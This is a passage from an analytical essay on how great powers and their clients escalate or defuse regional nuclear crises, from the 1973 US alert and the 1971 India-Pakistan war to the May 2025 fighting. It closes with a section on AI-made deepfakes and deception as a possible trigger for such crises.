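That day Sadat publicly asked the United States and the Soviet Union to send troops to enforce the ceasefire. Early that evening Kissinger told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would veto any resolution to send them. At 9:35 p.m. Dobrynin telephoned again to read out a letter from Brezhnev, *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*. Brezhnev proposed that the two countries urgently send forces to Egypt together. He wrote that if Nixon would not act jointly, the Soviet Union would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally".

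Several members of the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, had drafted the letter. According to the Defense Department history, Brezhnev added the threat himself, as a bluff to push the Americans into a joint force. If he had left it out, Washington could have ignored the proposal much more easily, as it had his earlier protests, but the proposal would not have looked like notice of an invasion.

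Kissinger took it as that. He asked Haig, the White House chief of staff, whether to wake the president, and Haig said no. Nixon was in the middle of the Watergate scandal. Four days earlier he had forced out the special prosecutor investigating him, in what became known as the Saturday Night Massacre, and Congress was now talking of impeachment. That evening he had told Kissinger by telephone that his enemies wanted to kill him and might succeed. In his memoirs, quoted by the Nixon Foundation (2014), Nixon says instead that when Haig told him of the letter, he asked for a meeting to plan a firm reaction. The telephone records do not support this, since at 10:20 p.m. Kissinger told Haig that he had not spoken to the president about it.

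Seven officials, none of them elected, met at about 10:40 p.m. They knew that seven Soviet airborne divisions were on alert and that Soviet ships were still carrying heavy cargoes to the region. The Soviet airlift had stopped, which might have freed the aircraft to carry troops. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought these signs showed planning. He called the Middle East the worst place in the world for a war with the Soviets, because America's allies would stay out of it. Kissinger suggested that if Soviet troops landed, the United States might tell Israel to attack Egypt's Third Army. Moorer pointed out that this would give the Soviets a justification for intervening.

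Kissinger considered several Soviet motives, including the possibility that Moscow sincerely felt cheated by Israel's ceasefire violations. He had better reason than most of the group to take this seriously, because he had told the Israelis they could keep fighting past the ceasefire deadline. Schlesinger did not know he had done so. If everyone had known, someone might have argued for addressing Brezhnev's complaint before responding to his threat.

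At 11:41 p.m., about an hour after the meeting began, Moorer ordered DEFCON 3. Strategic Air Command, the bomber and missile force, readied more than a thousand strike aircraft. To make the signal clear to Moscow, the officials also moved two aircraft carriers towards the eastern Mediterranean, recalled 75 B-52 bombers from Guam and alerted an airborne division. They drafted a reply to Brezhnev in Nixon's name and a message to Sadat. Kissinger wanted Sadat to withdraw his invitation to Soviet troops, according to a note in the State Department's *Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1973*.

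The group had less drastic options. Kissinger could have called Dobrynin to ask what "appropriate steps" meant, or offered that night to make Israel halt. The group could also have alerted only the forces that might have had to fight in Egypt. Kissinger believed that only a shock would stop Moscow in time, yet he also hoped to keep the alert from the public. That was never possible, because reservists' families were taking calls at home across the country. Kissinger learned from the radio the next morning that the news was out. Dobrynin (1973), in *From the Journal of A.F. Dobrynin*, recorded that he too heard about the alert on the radio, before the White House telephoned him.

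### How the crisis ended

Soviet intelligence detected the alert almost at once, and the Politburo met at 11:30 a.m. Moscow time (4:30 a.m. in Washington), more than an hour before the Americans replied to Brezhnev's letter. Soviet leaders therefore began discussing the worldwide alert before anyone had explained it to them.

A Soviet Foreign Ministry official who attended the meeting described it twenty years later in The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Showdown as Nixon Slept*. Brezhnev was indignant and could not see what his letter had to do with the alert. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, thought they should have answered mobilisation with mobilisation. The defence minister, Andrei Grechko, proposed calling up 50,000 to 70,000 men and sending troops to occupy the Golan Heights. The prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, rejected sending any troops, and the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko,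 said it would mean confrontation with the United States. Even Grechko admitted that the army was not ready. Brezhnev then suggested not responding, saying that Nixon had evidently become nervous and needed to cool down. Most of those present welcomed the idea.

The account relies on the memory of one official, who had reason to show his old colleagues as sensible. The outcome supports him, however, because the Soviet Union ordered no counter-alert and sent no army. Brezhnev replied mildly, mentioning observers and asking Washington to make Israel comply. Dobrynin (1973) noted that Kissinger was evidently satisfied when he received the reply.

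Sadat then dropped his request for superpower troops and accepted a UN force instead. On 25 October the Security Council created the force under Resolution 340, excluding soldiers from its five permanent members, including both superpowers. This resolved the dispute over troops, but Brezhnev's original grievance remained. Kissinger addressed it over the following days by pressing Israel to let food and other non-military supplies through to the Third Army, which he could have done on the 23rd.

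### Why did Washington order the alert?

Kissinger and Schlesinger said publicly, and believed, that they were responding to Soviet preparations, but the evidence was weaker than it looked. Washington had known since 10 October that the airborne divisions were on alert, and in two weeks they had not moved. The halt in the airlift could have preceded an invasion, but it could also have meant that the clients had enough supplies or that a ceasefire had just come into force. The official at the Politburo meeting wrote that the general staff had no plan to intervene. American officials could not have known that, and with a written threat in front of them it was reasonable to prepare for the worst, though this justifies readying troops better than it justifies a worldwide nuclear alert.

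A second explanation is that the alert was a response to a Soviet ship that American intelligence thought was carrying nuclear weapons to Egypt. The news agency JTA reported on declassified CIA briefings about the ship, which show only what analysts suspected was on board. The historian Tim Naftali, who reviewed the papers, treated this as the trigger. Schlesinger also recalled some evidence that the Soviets were starting to move nuclear weapons into Egypt. The ship probably made officials more alarmed, but Brezhnev's letter is the likelier trigger. They met within about an hour of receiving it, and nobody mentions such a cargo in the Defense Department history's detailed account of the meeting, which draws on Moorer's notes.

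Nixon very probably did not stage the crisis to distract the public from Watergate, although reporters suspected this at the time. He was asleep, and Kissinger wanted secrecy, though Nixon did boast about the crisis at a press conference two days later. But the scandal did affect the American response. Kissinger told the group that the Soviets now saw the president as unable to function, and Schlesinger later said that the alert was meant to show that the United States could still react. In fact, Soviet leaders did not have the impression of weakness that the Americans were trying to correct, because they barely understood Watergate and could not imagine that something they considered so minor might bring down a president.

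Radchenko (2018), in *Stumbling Toward Armageddon*, attributes Soviet actions to bad crisis management rather than the bid for influence that Americans had long seen in them. He used newly released Soviet records, including Brezhnev's daily schedule. Brezhnev had been working almost around the clock, taking calls from Sadat in the middle of the night, and was addicted to sleeping pills, which he mixed with alcohol. He wrote the letter at a hunting lodge where he had gone to rest. At the same time, he asked the Politburo to consider stationing warships off Tel Aviv or letting Egypt fire Soviet-supplied rockets deep into Israel, but his colleagues quietly dropped both ideas.

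Radchenko's reading explains the letter better than it explains the American response. It is also slightly at odds with the view that Brezhnev was calmly bluffing, although an exhausted man can still bluff, perhaps badly. The most convincing account is that Brezhnev had a genuine complaint but made a careless threat, and that American officials who thought their government looked weak responded with far more force than they needed.

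### The agreement signed four months earlier

Nixon and Brezhnev had signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, which set rules for this situation, on 22 June 1973. Each government agreed to avoid dangerous crises and military confrontations with the other, and not to threaten force against the other, its allies or third countries where this might endanger peace. If a dispute anywhere, even between two other countries, seemed to risk nuclear war, they were to "immediately enter into urgent consultations" and make every effort to avert it.

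In October both governments fell short of the agreement. Moscow learned that its clients were about to attack and did not consult Washington. Kissinger did consult in Moscow, but undercut the result within a day. Brezhnev's letter partly met the requirement to consult, since it proposed joint action, but its threat was hard to reconcile with the promise not to make threats. American officials raised the readiness of their nuclear forces, then replied to the letter six hours later.

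The agreement's text made this easier. It left each side's obligations to its allies unchanged and did not say what to do when helping a client conflicted with avoiding a confrontation, as it did every day that month. It also provided for no inspections or penalties. Kissinger, who had helped negotiate it, later wrote that it had achieved little that was positive. It may have achieved slightly more than that, because most of the Politburo wanted to protect the improvement in relations that it stood for, which gave them one more reason not to respond to the alert.

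### Entrapment on both sides

Of the four routes, entrapment fits the 1973 crisis best. Each superpower became more involved because it feared that its client, and its own weapons, would be seen to lose. The crisis was not a catalytic war, because Sadat did not want the superpowers to fight and nobody disguised an attack. The evidence that Israel had a catalytic posture is too weak to support that explanation. American and Soviet warships were close together in the Mediterranean, and an accident there could have made the crisis worse, but no clash between them caused the alert.

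The patrons also brought some of this on themselves. Kissinger offered Israel leeway on the ceasefire without being tricked into it, and Israel took more than he meant to give. Christensen and Snyder's argument that a superpower can limit its commitment to a small client is partly right, since each government did eventually restrain itself or its client, but only after the confrontation had started.

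War was probably not close on the night of 24 October, though it was closer than the quiet ending suggests. It would have required the Soviet Union to send troops it had not prepared, the United States to land its own in response, and the two to start shooting. Both sides also had nuclear forces that could survive a first strike, so Brezhnev did not have to act before he got an explanation. But Grechko had proposed sending Soviet troops, and the Americans had discussed landing theirs. Nixon was asleep and thought too distraught to wake, and Brezhnev was exhausted and dependent on sedatives. If Egypt's Third Army had surrendered that week, Brezhnev would have found it much harder to do nothing.

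## What do the United States and China have at stake in South Asian crises?

Two years before the 1973 alert, Nixon and Kissinger risked a confrontation with the Soviet Union over a war between India and Pakistan, and tried to bring China into it. India and Pakistan have fought over Kashmir since they became independent in 1947. China borders both countries and also controls part of Kashmir. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and any war between them could now become nuclear.

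| Crisis | Whom the great powers backed | Did they raise or lower the pressure? | Did they confront each other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 war | The Soviet Union backed India; the United States and China backed Pakistan | Washington raised it | Yes, Washington and Moscow, with warnings and warships |
| Kargil, 1999 | Washington sided with India; China stayed neutral | Washington lowered it | No |
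| 2001–02 standoff | Washington worked with both sides; China was closer to Pakistan | Washington lowered it | No |
| Balakot, 2019 | Washington leaned towards India; China was closer to Pakistan | Washington did little to restrain India, then lowered it | No |
| May 2025 | Washington backed neither side; China had armed Pakistan | Washington stood aside, then lowered it; China's effect is disputed | No |

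### The 1971 war

Pakistan then had two wings, with more than 1,000 miles of India between them. In December 1970 a party from the eastern wing won a majority in the national assembly. The military ruler, Yahya Khan, who governed from the west, postponed the assembly's opening, and in March 1971 his army began a campaign of mass killing in the east. About ten million people fled to India. India armed guerrillas among them and sent its own troops over the border in November. On 3 December Pakistan bombed Indian airfields, and full-scale war began.

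Nixon and Kissinger had little hope of keeping Pakistan whole, and Kissinger expected the east to become independent eventually. Their main concern was China. Yahya had carried their secret messages to Beijing, and according to the National Security Archive (2005), Nixon wanted to show the Chinese that Washington would support its allies. The opening to China also pushed India towards Moscow. *Superpower Relations, Backchannels, and the Subcontinent*, a study of Nixon's tapes and his private exchanges with Soviet leaders, describes how India revived an unsigned treaty with the Soviet Union after Nixon announced he would visit Beijing. The two governments signed it on 9 August and agreed to consult if another country attacked either of them.

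In July 1971, Kissinger told Indian officials that the United States would back them against Chinese pressure "under any conceivable circumstance", according to a meeting record published in Sajit Gandhi's *The Tilt* (2002). Five months later, he urged China to put pressure on India.

By then India had nearly conquered the east. A CIA report had convinced Nixon and Kissinger that India would next destroy Pakistan's army in the west and break up the rest of the country. Open's *Playing at War* describes three steps that Kissinger proposed: illegally letting Iran and Jordan send American aircraft to Pakistan, secretly asking China to mass troops on India's border, and sending an aircraft carrier group. Nixon agreed to all three on 8 December.

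Two days later Kissinger met China's UN ambassador, Huang Hua, although Washington did not yet have diplomatic relations with Beijing. He told Huang that if China saw the war as a threat to its security and acted to protect itself, the United States would oppose anyone who interfered. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the State Department's documents on the crisis describes this as a promise to shield the Chinese from Moscow if they used force against India to help Pakistan.

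On 12 December Kissinger was discussing the war with Nixon when Haig, then his deputy, brought word that Huang wanted an urgent meeting. The Chinese had never asked for one before, and Kissinger concluded that they were accepting his offer and were about to attack India. In an account published by Time, he wrote that the Soviet Union was committed to using force against China if that happened. In the White House tape transcript reprinted in Outlook India's *India Will Stand Before The Whole World As A Naked Aggressor*, Nixon asked what the United States should do if the Soviets attacked: "Start lobbing nuclear weapons in, is that what you mean?" Kissinger answered that the United States would have to go on alert, send forces and perhaps give China bombing support. He also saw a chance to blockade the North Vietnamese port of Haiphong.

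Nixon and Kissinger considered telling the Chinese to hold back. Kissinger thought this would wreck the new relationship with Beijing, and that a Soviet humiliation of China would endanger American security for decades. Nixon doubted that the Soviet Union and China would fight, but he did not withdraw the promise. The two men had discussed a nuclear alert because of a war over territory that Kissinger expected Pakistan to lose.

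Haig met Huang in New York that afternoon for half an hour, according to the CIA's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1971). Huang read a statement saying that China would accept an immediate ceasefire followed by a withdrawal, and that it was increasing its aid to Pakistan. He did not announce the attack on India that Kissinger had inferred from a break in diplomatic routine.

Haig told Huang that American warships would pass through the Strait of Malacca the next day on their way to the Indian Ocean. The Soviet Union sent its own warships in response, so a clash at sea remained possible. But Pakistan's forces in the east surrendered on 16 December, and a ceasefire took effect the following day.

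Nixon and Kissinger later claimed to have saved West Pakistan. Before they learned that China was staying out, Moscow had already assured them that India would not attack West Pakistan. It is hard to know how much American pressure contributed without fuller Indian and Soviet records. *Superpower Relations, Backchannels, and the Subcontinent* partly defends them against the charge of recklessness because they were in frequent contact with Moscow. This defence has a serious weakness, because Kissinger said on the tape that they could not warn the Soviets against attacking China until the Chinese had moved, since an earlier warning would look like collusion. Moscow would therefore have learned of the American commitment only when it was already deciding how to respond to China's move.

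Entrapment explains only part of this crisis. According to Open, General Niazi, the Pakistani commander in the east, said his superiors told him to hold out for help from the Chinese and the Americans. But Nixon and Kissinger asked China to join the war because they saw India as a Soviet proxy and a Pakistani defeat as a Soviet victory, not because Pakistan tricked them into it. A patron with such views can spread a regional war without prompting from its client.

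### Kargil, the 2001–02 standoff and Balakot

After the Cold War, the United States no longer had a rival superpower to oppose in South Asia. Bhardwaj (2025), in *The United States' Role in the Recent India-Pakistan Crisis*, writes that after the 1998 nuclear tests, one of the central US goals in the region was to keep any crisis from escalating out of control.

In early 1999 Pakistani soldiers posing as Kashmiri militants crossed the Line of Control, which separates Indian-held from Pakistani-held Kashmir, and occupied mountain posts near the Indian town of Kargil. India attacked them but kept its aircraft on its own side of the line. Pakistan's leaders hoped that fear of nuclear war would make outside powers stop the fighting while Pakistan still held the posts. China gave them no such help and stayed neutral when Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif visited Beijing in June.

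On 4 July Sharif flew to Washington. Pakistan had succeeded in bringing in the Americans, but they took India's side, and President Bill Clinton insisted on a withdrawal. Bruce Riedel, the aide who sat in on their talks, later wrote that Clinton asked Sharif whether he knew that his army was preparing nuclear missiles, and that Sharif seemed taken aback. Pakistani officials have denied any such preparation. Sharif agreed to withdraw, and in October his army overthrew him.

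On 13 December 2001 gunmen attacked the Indian parliament. India blamed militant groups based in Pakistan and moved about half a million troops towards the border. Pakistan mobilised too, and the armies faced each other for ten months. In May 2002 militants killed more than 30 people at an Indian army camp, many of them soldiers' wives and children, and India came close to invading. Richard Armitage, the American deputy secretary of state, then persuaded Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, to promise to permanently stop militants from crossing into Indian-held Kashmir, and conveyed the promise to Indian leaders in Delhi. The American government had also advised its citizens to leave India, which alarmed foreign businesses and may have made Indian leaders more willing to accept the promise. China called for restraint and did nothing to obstruct the Americans.

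American forces were using Pakistani bases for the war in Afghanistan throughout this standoff. An Indian attack on Pakistan might have killed some of them, which gave India a reason not to bomb but also meant that an attack could have involved the United States by accident.

In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary troops in Kashmir, and the Pakistan-based group Jaish-e-Mohammed claimed responsibility. Bhardwaj notes that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo and National Security Adviser John Bolton supported India's right to defend itself and did not call for restraint. India then bombed a site near Balakot, its first air strike on undisputed Pakistani territory since 1971. Pakistan retaliated the next day, shot down an Indian fighter and captured its pilot.

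Pompeo and Bolton now feared nuclear escalation and spent much of a night on the phone. Pompeo wrote in his memoirs that an Indian official told him Pakistan had begun to prepare its nuclear weapons. Trump did not receive a briefing until the next morning. Pakistan released the pilot two days after capturing him, which gave both governments a way to stop. It is hard to know how much the calls helped end the crisis, because Pakistan had its own reasons to stop after a success.

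### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist area in Indian-held Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and suspended their treaty on sharing the Indus river system. Pakistan said it would treat any diversion of the water as an act of war. Trump said the two countries would "get it figured out one way or the other". In earlier crises senior American officials had flown to both capitals, but Bhardwaj found no such visits in the two weeks before India attacked.

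The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), by Christopher Clary, reconstructs the fighting from debris, satellite images and official briefings. Early on 7 May India struck nine sites that it linked to militants. Two of them, at Muridke and Bahawalpur, were deeper inside Pakistani Punjab than any Indian attack since 1971. India avoided military targets to show restraint, which left Pakistan's air defences intact. Within hours Pakistan had probably shot down several Indian aircraft, perhaps as many as four.

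For the next two nights Pakistan sent drones into India, several hundred of them by India's count. India replied with drone attacks on air defence sites, including a radar in Lahore. Pakistan's military spokesmen denied sending any drones, so many Pakistanis saw India's attacks as unprovoked.

Both sides escalated their attacks on the night of 9 May. Pakistan fired more ballistic missiles than on earlier nights, when it may have fired none, and India probably intercepted many of those that were on course to hit their targets. India struck at least eleven military sites in Pakistan. One was Nur Khan air base, which is near the capital and little more than a kilometre from the offices of the division that plans how Pakistan would use its nuclear weapons. Fewer than 200 people appear to have died in the four days of fighting, many of them in shelling along the Line of Control.

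Washington's attitude changed shortly before the last night of the war. On 8 May, Vice-President J. D. Vance said the war was "fundamentally none of our business". The next day he called the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, to warn of a dramatic escalation. Bhardwaj dates the fear of nuclear escalation to 10 May and links it to the strike on Nur Khan, near the nuclear headquarters. The Stimson Center chronology suggests that the fear began earlier. Vance called at about noon in Washington, which was 9 p.m. in Pakistan and about five and a half hours before the strike. Officials told CNN that he had seen alarming intelligence that morning, but did not say what it was.

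The intelligence may have concerned Pakistan's missiles or its nuclear forces. If Pakistan had moved nuclear weapons so that American satellites would detect them, it would have been returning to the catalytic posture that, according to Narang, it gave up in 1998. No public evidence shows that Pakistan moved weapons for this purpose. Pakistan sent a more open signal on the morning of 10 May, when its military announced a meeting of the National Command Authority, the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons. Three hours later the defence minister said that no such meeting was scheduled. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, spoke to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, at around the time of the announcement. The announcement could have prompted the call, but the order of events is uncertain.

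### Who brought about the ceasefire?

Trump announced the ceasefire on social media on the afternoon of 10 May, Indian time, and said that the United States had mediated it. Rubio added that India and Pakistan would begin talks on many issues at a neutral site. Trump later said that he had used trade to persuade them.

India denied all of this. It said that the head of Pakistan's military operations telephoned his Indian counterpart to ask for a halt, and that the two officers reached an agreement at 3:30 p.m. without outside help. Pakistan thanked Trump and said in June that it would nominate him for the Nobel Peace Prize. In December 2025, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, listed the tension between India and Pakistan among the disputes he said China had mediated that year. India rejected that claim as well, and Pakistan endorsed it.

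The American and Indian accounts of the ceasefire are easier to reconcile than either government admits. The Stimson Center reconstruction suggests that Rubio first secured Pakistan's agreement to seek a ceasefire, then called India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar. According to an Indian journalist close to the government, Jaishankar answered that any proposal had to come through the military hotline. The Pakistani officer had tried the hotline at 9:15 that morning, but his Indian counterpart had not picked up, and they first spoke at 1:15 p.m. The two officers made the agreement, but Rubio and India's strikes the night before probably both helped bring it about.

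Each government also had a motive for its version. Since 1972 India has insisted on settling its disputes with Pakistan without third parties, so it could not easily credit Washington. Pakistan wants outsiders to take up Kashmir and gains by thanking them. Trump's claim about trade rests mainly on his own word. The evidence for Chinese mediation is weaker than the evidence for Rubio's role. Wang spoke to both sides on 10 May and Beijing publicly urged restraint, but nothing released so far shows that India or Pakistan changed course as a result.

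### Chinese weapons and intelligence

Pakistan fought with modern Chinese weapons, including J-10 fighters, PL-15 air-to-air missiles and HQ-9 air defences. An American official told Reuters that a J-10 had helped to shoot down Indian aircraft. Missile debris in India proves that Pakistan fired PL-15s, although India's air force said that they missed. A retired Indian general thought the HQ-9 was a more likely cause of any losses. India at first refused to discuss its losses, but on 31 May its most senior officer, General Anil Chauhan, admitted that it had lost aircraft, without saying how many.

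India made a more serious allegation about intelligence. In May the head of a research centre under its defence ministry said that China had helped Pakistan reorganise its radars and adjust its satellite coverage of India in the two weeks before the strikes. In July Lieutenant General Rahul Singh, the deputy chief of the Indian army, said that China had given Pakistan live information during the fighting. He said that during talks between the two sides' officers, the Pakistanis said they knew a particular Indian force was ready to attack and asked India to pull it back.

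Munir dismissed the claim that Pakistan had needed outside help. China's foreign ministry said its defence cooperation with Pakistan was not aimed at any third party, but Pakistan's defence minister described intelligence sharing between the two countries as normal.

Singh's story shows at most that Pakistan knew about the Indian force. Pakistan could have learned this from its own sensors, a commercial satellite company or another friendly government. Indian officers also had a reason to emphasise Chinese help after losing aircraft to a weaker neighbour. So many false reports circulated in May 2025, some illustrated with AI-made images, that any claim about the crisis needs independent support. The allegation is still plausible, because China has far more satellites than Pakistan and wants to know how its weapons perform.

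Supplying Pakistan with live targeting data would make China a participant in the fighting. If the Indian government believed Chinese satellites were guiding missiles towards its air bases, it might try to jam the satellites. Selling Pakistan fighter jets years in advance does not create that danger.

### Playing to the mediator

The political scientist Moeed Yusuf, who later became Pakistan's national security adviser, argued in *Brokering Peace in Nuclear Environments* (2018) that crises like these have three sides. Cold War theorists usually pictured two nuclear powers, each trying to frighten the other into backing down. Yusuf wrote that when the two are regional powers, a stronger outsider that fears nuclear war will step in, and the two rivals will shape their behaviour to influence it. He called this brokered bargaining and illustrated it with Kargil, the 2001–02 standoff and the crisis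 after the 2008 terrorist attack on Mumbai.

The mediator cares more about stopping the fighting than about who is right. Each rival therefore tries to look dangerous enough for the mediator to act, but reasonable enough for it to press the other side. India's mobilisation in 2002 threatened Pakistan and gave Washington a reason to press Musharraf about militants. In May 2025 India called its first strikes "focused, measured, and non-escalatory in nature", which was unlikely to impress Pakistanis but might reassure Americans. Both rivals also have reason not to defy the mediator, because a state that does may lose the mediator's support when it most needs it.

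Brokered bargaining can end a crisis, but the expectation of rescue may also make the next one more likely. Let G be what a government expects to gain from a limited attack, p the chance that the attack would lead to a nuclear war if nobody intervened, L the loss from that war, and r the chance that a mediator would prevent it. Ignoring other costs, the attack looks worthwhile if

G > p × (1 − r) × L

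Suppose, with invented figures, that a government values the gain from an attack at 1 and the loss from a nuclear war at 1,000, and that an attack has a 1% chance of leading to nuclear war if no mediator steps in. Without a mediator, the expected loss is 10, which exceeds the gain, so the government holds back. If it is 95% sure that a mediator will prevent nuclear war, the expected loss falls to 0.5 and it attacks. The mediator makes each attack 20 times less likely to end in nuclear war, but also causes an attack that would not otherwise have happened. If the mediator doesn't step in as the government expected, the attack carries the full 1% risk.

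Bhardwaj thinks Washington's conduct in 2025 had this effect. Its early indifference let the fighting escalate quickly, and its late intervention suggested that the United States would always step in once a crisis became dangerous enough. Governments that draw this lesson will be tempted to escalate sooner in the next crisis.

The argument depends on rescue coming on acceptable terms, and in 1999 it did not. Clinton made Pakistan give up everything it had taken, which should have discouraged a repeat. India also had reasons to attack in 2019 and 2025 unrelated, for the most part, to Washington, including public anger and a wish to deter further terrorism. Its strikes have grown partly because it now has better missiles and drones. Expecting rescue probably encourages some risk-taking, but we cannot tell how much from these crises. Refusing to mediate would be a poor remedy, since Washington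 might refuse in the one crisis where p is high.

### What each power wants

The United States has wanted above all to prevent a nuclear war in South Asia. It also wants a strong India to balance China in Asia. These aims can conflict, because pressing India to limit its retaliation after a terrorist attack makes war less likely but also suggests to Indians that Washington will not support them in a fight with China. American companies are also building large data centres in India that a future enemy might consider targets.

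China has invested heavily in Pakistani roads, power stations and the port of Gwadar. It values Pakistan as a partner that keeps part of India's army away from the Chinese border, and as the main customer for its weapons. But it trades heavily with India, and a nuclear war between two of its neighbours would be a disaster for China. These interests help explain why China has armed Pakistan generously while urging it to be careful.

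Some Chinese scholars argue that Beijing's presence restrains India. An Indian general planning a war with Pakistan has to leave troops facing China, and cannot be sure what China would do if Pakistan were about to collapse. The 1971 war gives this view some support, because India waited until December partly so that snow would close the Himalayan passes to Chinese troops. But India still attacked and broke up Pakistan, China's partner. In 2025 it struck deep inside Pakistan even though Islamabad and Beijing had much closer ties by then. China's presence seems to affect the timing and size of Indian operations more than the decision to use force. It may also push India to look to the United States as a counterweight.

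### Do India and Pakistan have opposing patrons?

India and Pakistan had opposing great-power patrons in 1971, when the Soviet Union backed India while the United States and China backed Pakistan. Some commentators are therefore wrong to believe that this is happening now for the first time. The narrower claim that Washington and Beijing are on opposite sides for the first time is closer to the truth, but even this has a partial precedent in 1965, when China threatened India during the India-Pakistan war and the United States warned China to stay out.

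China is clearly Pakistan's patron. It supplied about four-fifths of Pakistan's arms imports in the five years to 2024. The United States is much less clearly a patron of India. Russia and France each sold India far more weapons than the United States did in that period, and when India fought Pakistan in May 2025, it relied on French missiles, Israeli drones, Russian air defences and a missile developed with Russia. The United States has no treaty obligation to defend India. It still helps Pakistan maintain its American F-16 fighters, and it raised tariffs on many Indian goods to 50% three months after the 2025 ceasefire.

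The United States has also begun using Pakistan as a go-between with Iran. Al-Monitor's *Why is Pakistan involved in a US-Iran peace deal?* (2026) reports that in March 2026, a few weeks into the American war with Iran, Pakistan confirmed it was carrying messages between the two governments. In June its prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, announced a deal to end the war. The truce did not hold, and Xinhua's *China, Pakistan call on U.S., Iran to cease fire, resume talks* (2026) reports that in July China and Pakistan jointly urged the two sides to stop fighting and resume talks. Wang praised Pakistan's mediation and promised to support it. Because the United States and China were both relying on Pakistan to mediate, both have a reason to keep it out of another war with India.

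China is firmly attached to Pakistan, while the United States leans towards India but wants to keep working with both countries. The next crisis could change this if India became convinced that China was giving Pakistan live intelligence and asked Washington for the same. American officials reportedly gave India real-time information about Chinese positions during a border clash in December 2022, which is a possible precedent. If China and the United States both supplied live intelligence during a war between India and Pakistan, each would be helping to aim weapons at the other's partner.

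## How could AI make a regional crisis spread?

AI played no part in the confrontations of 1962, 1971 or 1973. In a future crisis, someone could use it to deceive a government. Automated warning and targeting could leave patrons too little time to restrain their clients, and a patron that supplies AI-based intelligence could become a party to its client's attacks. Governments may also ask language models, the technology behind chatbots, for advice. Researchers have tested what these models recommend in simulated crises.

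### Deception

To start a catalytic war during the Cold War, a provoker needed a nuclear weapon, a way to deliver it and a way to stay hidden. Johnson argues that a modern provoker may need only to corrupt the information that two nuclear powers rely on. He describes three fictional scenarios in an essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point.

In one scenario, an armed group carries out a cyber operation against two rival states and makes each believe that the other is responsible. One of them expects an attack and strikes first, and the other sees this as unprovoked aggression. In another, someone floods social media and public mapping sites with false satellite images of a state moving its mobile nuclear missiles. The state's rival cannot check the images in time, and its generals press for a strike before the missiles can launch. In the last, a government hires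 hackers to plant a deepfake, a fabricated video or recording made with AI, in a country's AI-assisted intelligence system. The deepfake shows a rival's commanders planning to attack that country. The country attacks first, and the rival retaliates because it fears losing its leaders.

All three deceptions push leaders towards Schelling's threshold for striking first. Johnson thinks such deception has become easier because armed forces collect more data than their officers can check, and operators may trust a machine's judgement over their own. Frightened leaders also tend to accept evidence that fits what they already expect.

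These scenarios are weakest where they require a government to start a war on evidence it has barely checked. A state can check the missile bases with its own satellites or, if it has none, ask its patron. Johnson concedes that software might expose a fake, or that the accused government might reassure its rival in private. His scenarios are more believable if they lead to a conventional air strike, a military alert or a client's appeal for help rather than nuclear war. Catalytic escalation can begin with any of these, so his argument may matter more for ordinary regional crises than for the nuclear war he emphasises.

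A fake news story has already prompted a government minister to issue a nuclear warning. On 23 December 2016, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. He was reacting to an article on the website AWD News, which claimed that Israel's defence minister had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it sent troops to Syria. Dawn's *Khawaja Asif reacts to fake news, Israeli defence ministry clarifies position* (2016) pointed out that the article's headline and first paragraph contradicted each other. IBTimes UK's *Pakistan defence minister issues nuclear threat against Israel* noted that Moshe Ya'alon, the minister quoted in the article, had left office in May. Israel's defence ministry said the story was entirely false.

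The forgery was crude and did not need AI, and a telephone call would have exposed it. But Asif issued a statement, not an order, and there is no public sign that Pakistan changed the readiness of its forces. Pakistan and Israel were also not in a crisis at the time. If they had been, Israeli officials would have had to consider whether his tweet was a deliberate nuclear signal.

On 8 May 2025, during the fighting between India and Pakistan, a video spread in which the Pakistani military's chief spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, appeared to admit the loss of two fighter jets. Chatterjee (2025), in *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*, reported the next day that the voice was AI-generated and did not match his lip movements. Two Indian news outlets, The Statesman and the Free Press Journal, had already published stories based on the video, but later removed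 them, according to the Indian fact-checking site Alt News.

Another deepfake altered a 2020 clip of Trump so that he seemed to accuse India of breaking the ceasefire with a drone attack on Pakistani civilians. It had more than 344,000 views on Facebook, according to Full Fact's *Video of Donald Trump talking about India and Pakistan is a deepfake* (2025). It came closer to Johnson's idea because it invented a position for an outside power, the United States, which had just helped stop the fighting. Indian leaders who believed it might have concluded that Washington had taken Pakistan's side, although they could have checked with American officials within minutes.

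BOOM, the fact-checking site that exposed the Chaudhry video, published more than 30 fact-checks of synthetic media in the months after the conflict began. It traced many of the fakes to a group of accounts based in Pakistan. This is evidence of where the accounts were, but it does not establish who directed them.

Much of the deception required no AI. Global Voices' *Fake visuals, defamed civilians, and fabricated wars* (2026) reports that Aaj Tak, one of India's largest Hindi news channels, presented 2023 footage of Israeli air strikes on Gaza as Indian strikes on Bahawalpur. The Indian outlet Newslaundry's *Fake pilots, fake missiles, fake news* (2025) found that a Pakistani-run account had used footage from Sudan's war to claim that an Indian air base had been destroyed. It also accused Pakistan's state news agency of inventing a report that an Indian air defence system had been destroyed.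 Global Voices (2025) quotes an Indian account that told its followers to spread anything damaging to Pakistan, "true or false". AI gave more fakes to people who were already sharing old footage and invented reports.

It is still unclear whether any of these fakes changed an official decision in May 2025. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) claims that deepfakes and automated campaigns have misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. It adds that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-made images and shared them, but it does not link any image to a military order. Most of the intelligence that reached Indian and Pakistani leaders during the fighting is still secret, and a government that had acted on a fake would have strong reason to hide it. Fakes may also affect decisions indirectly, through public opinion. If voters believe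 that their side is winning, or that the enemy has broken a truce, their government will find it harder to accept a ceasefire.

### Less time for patrons to intervene

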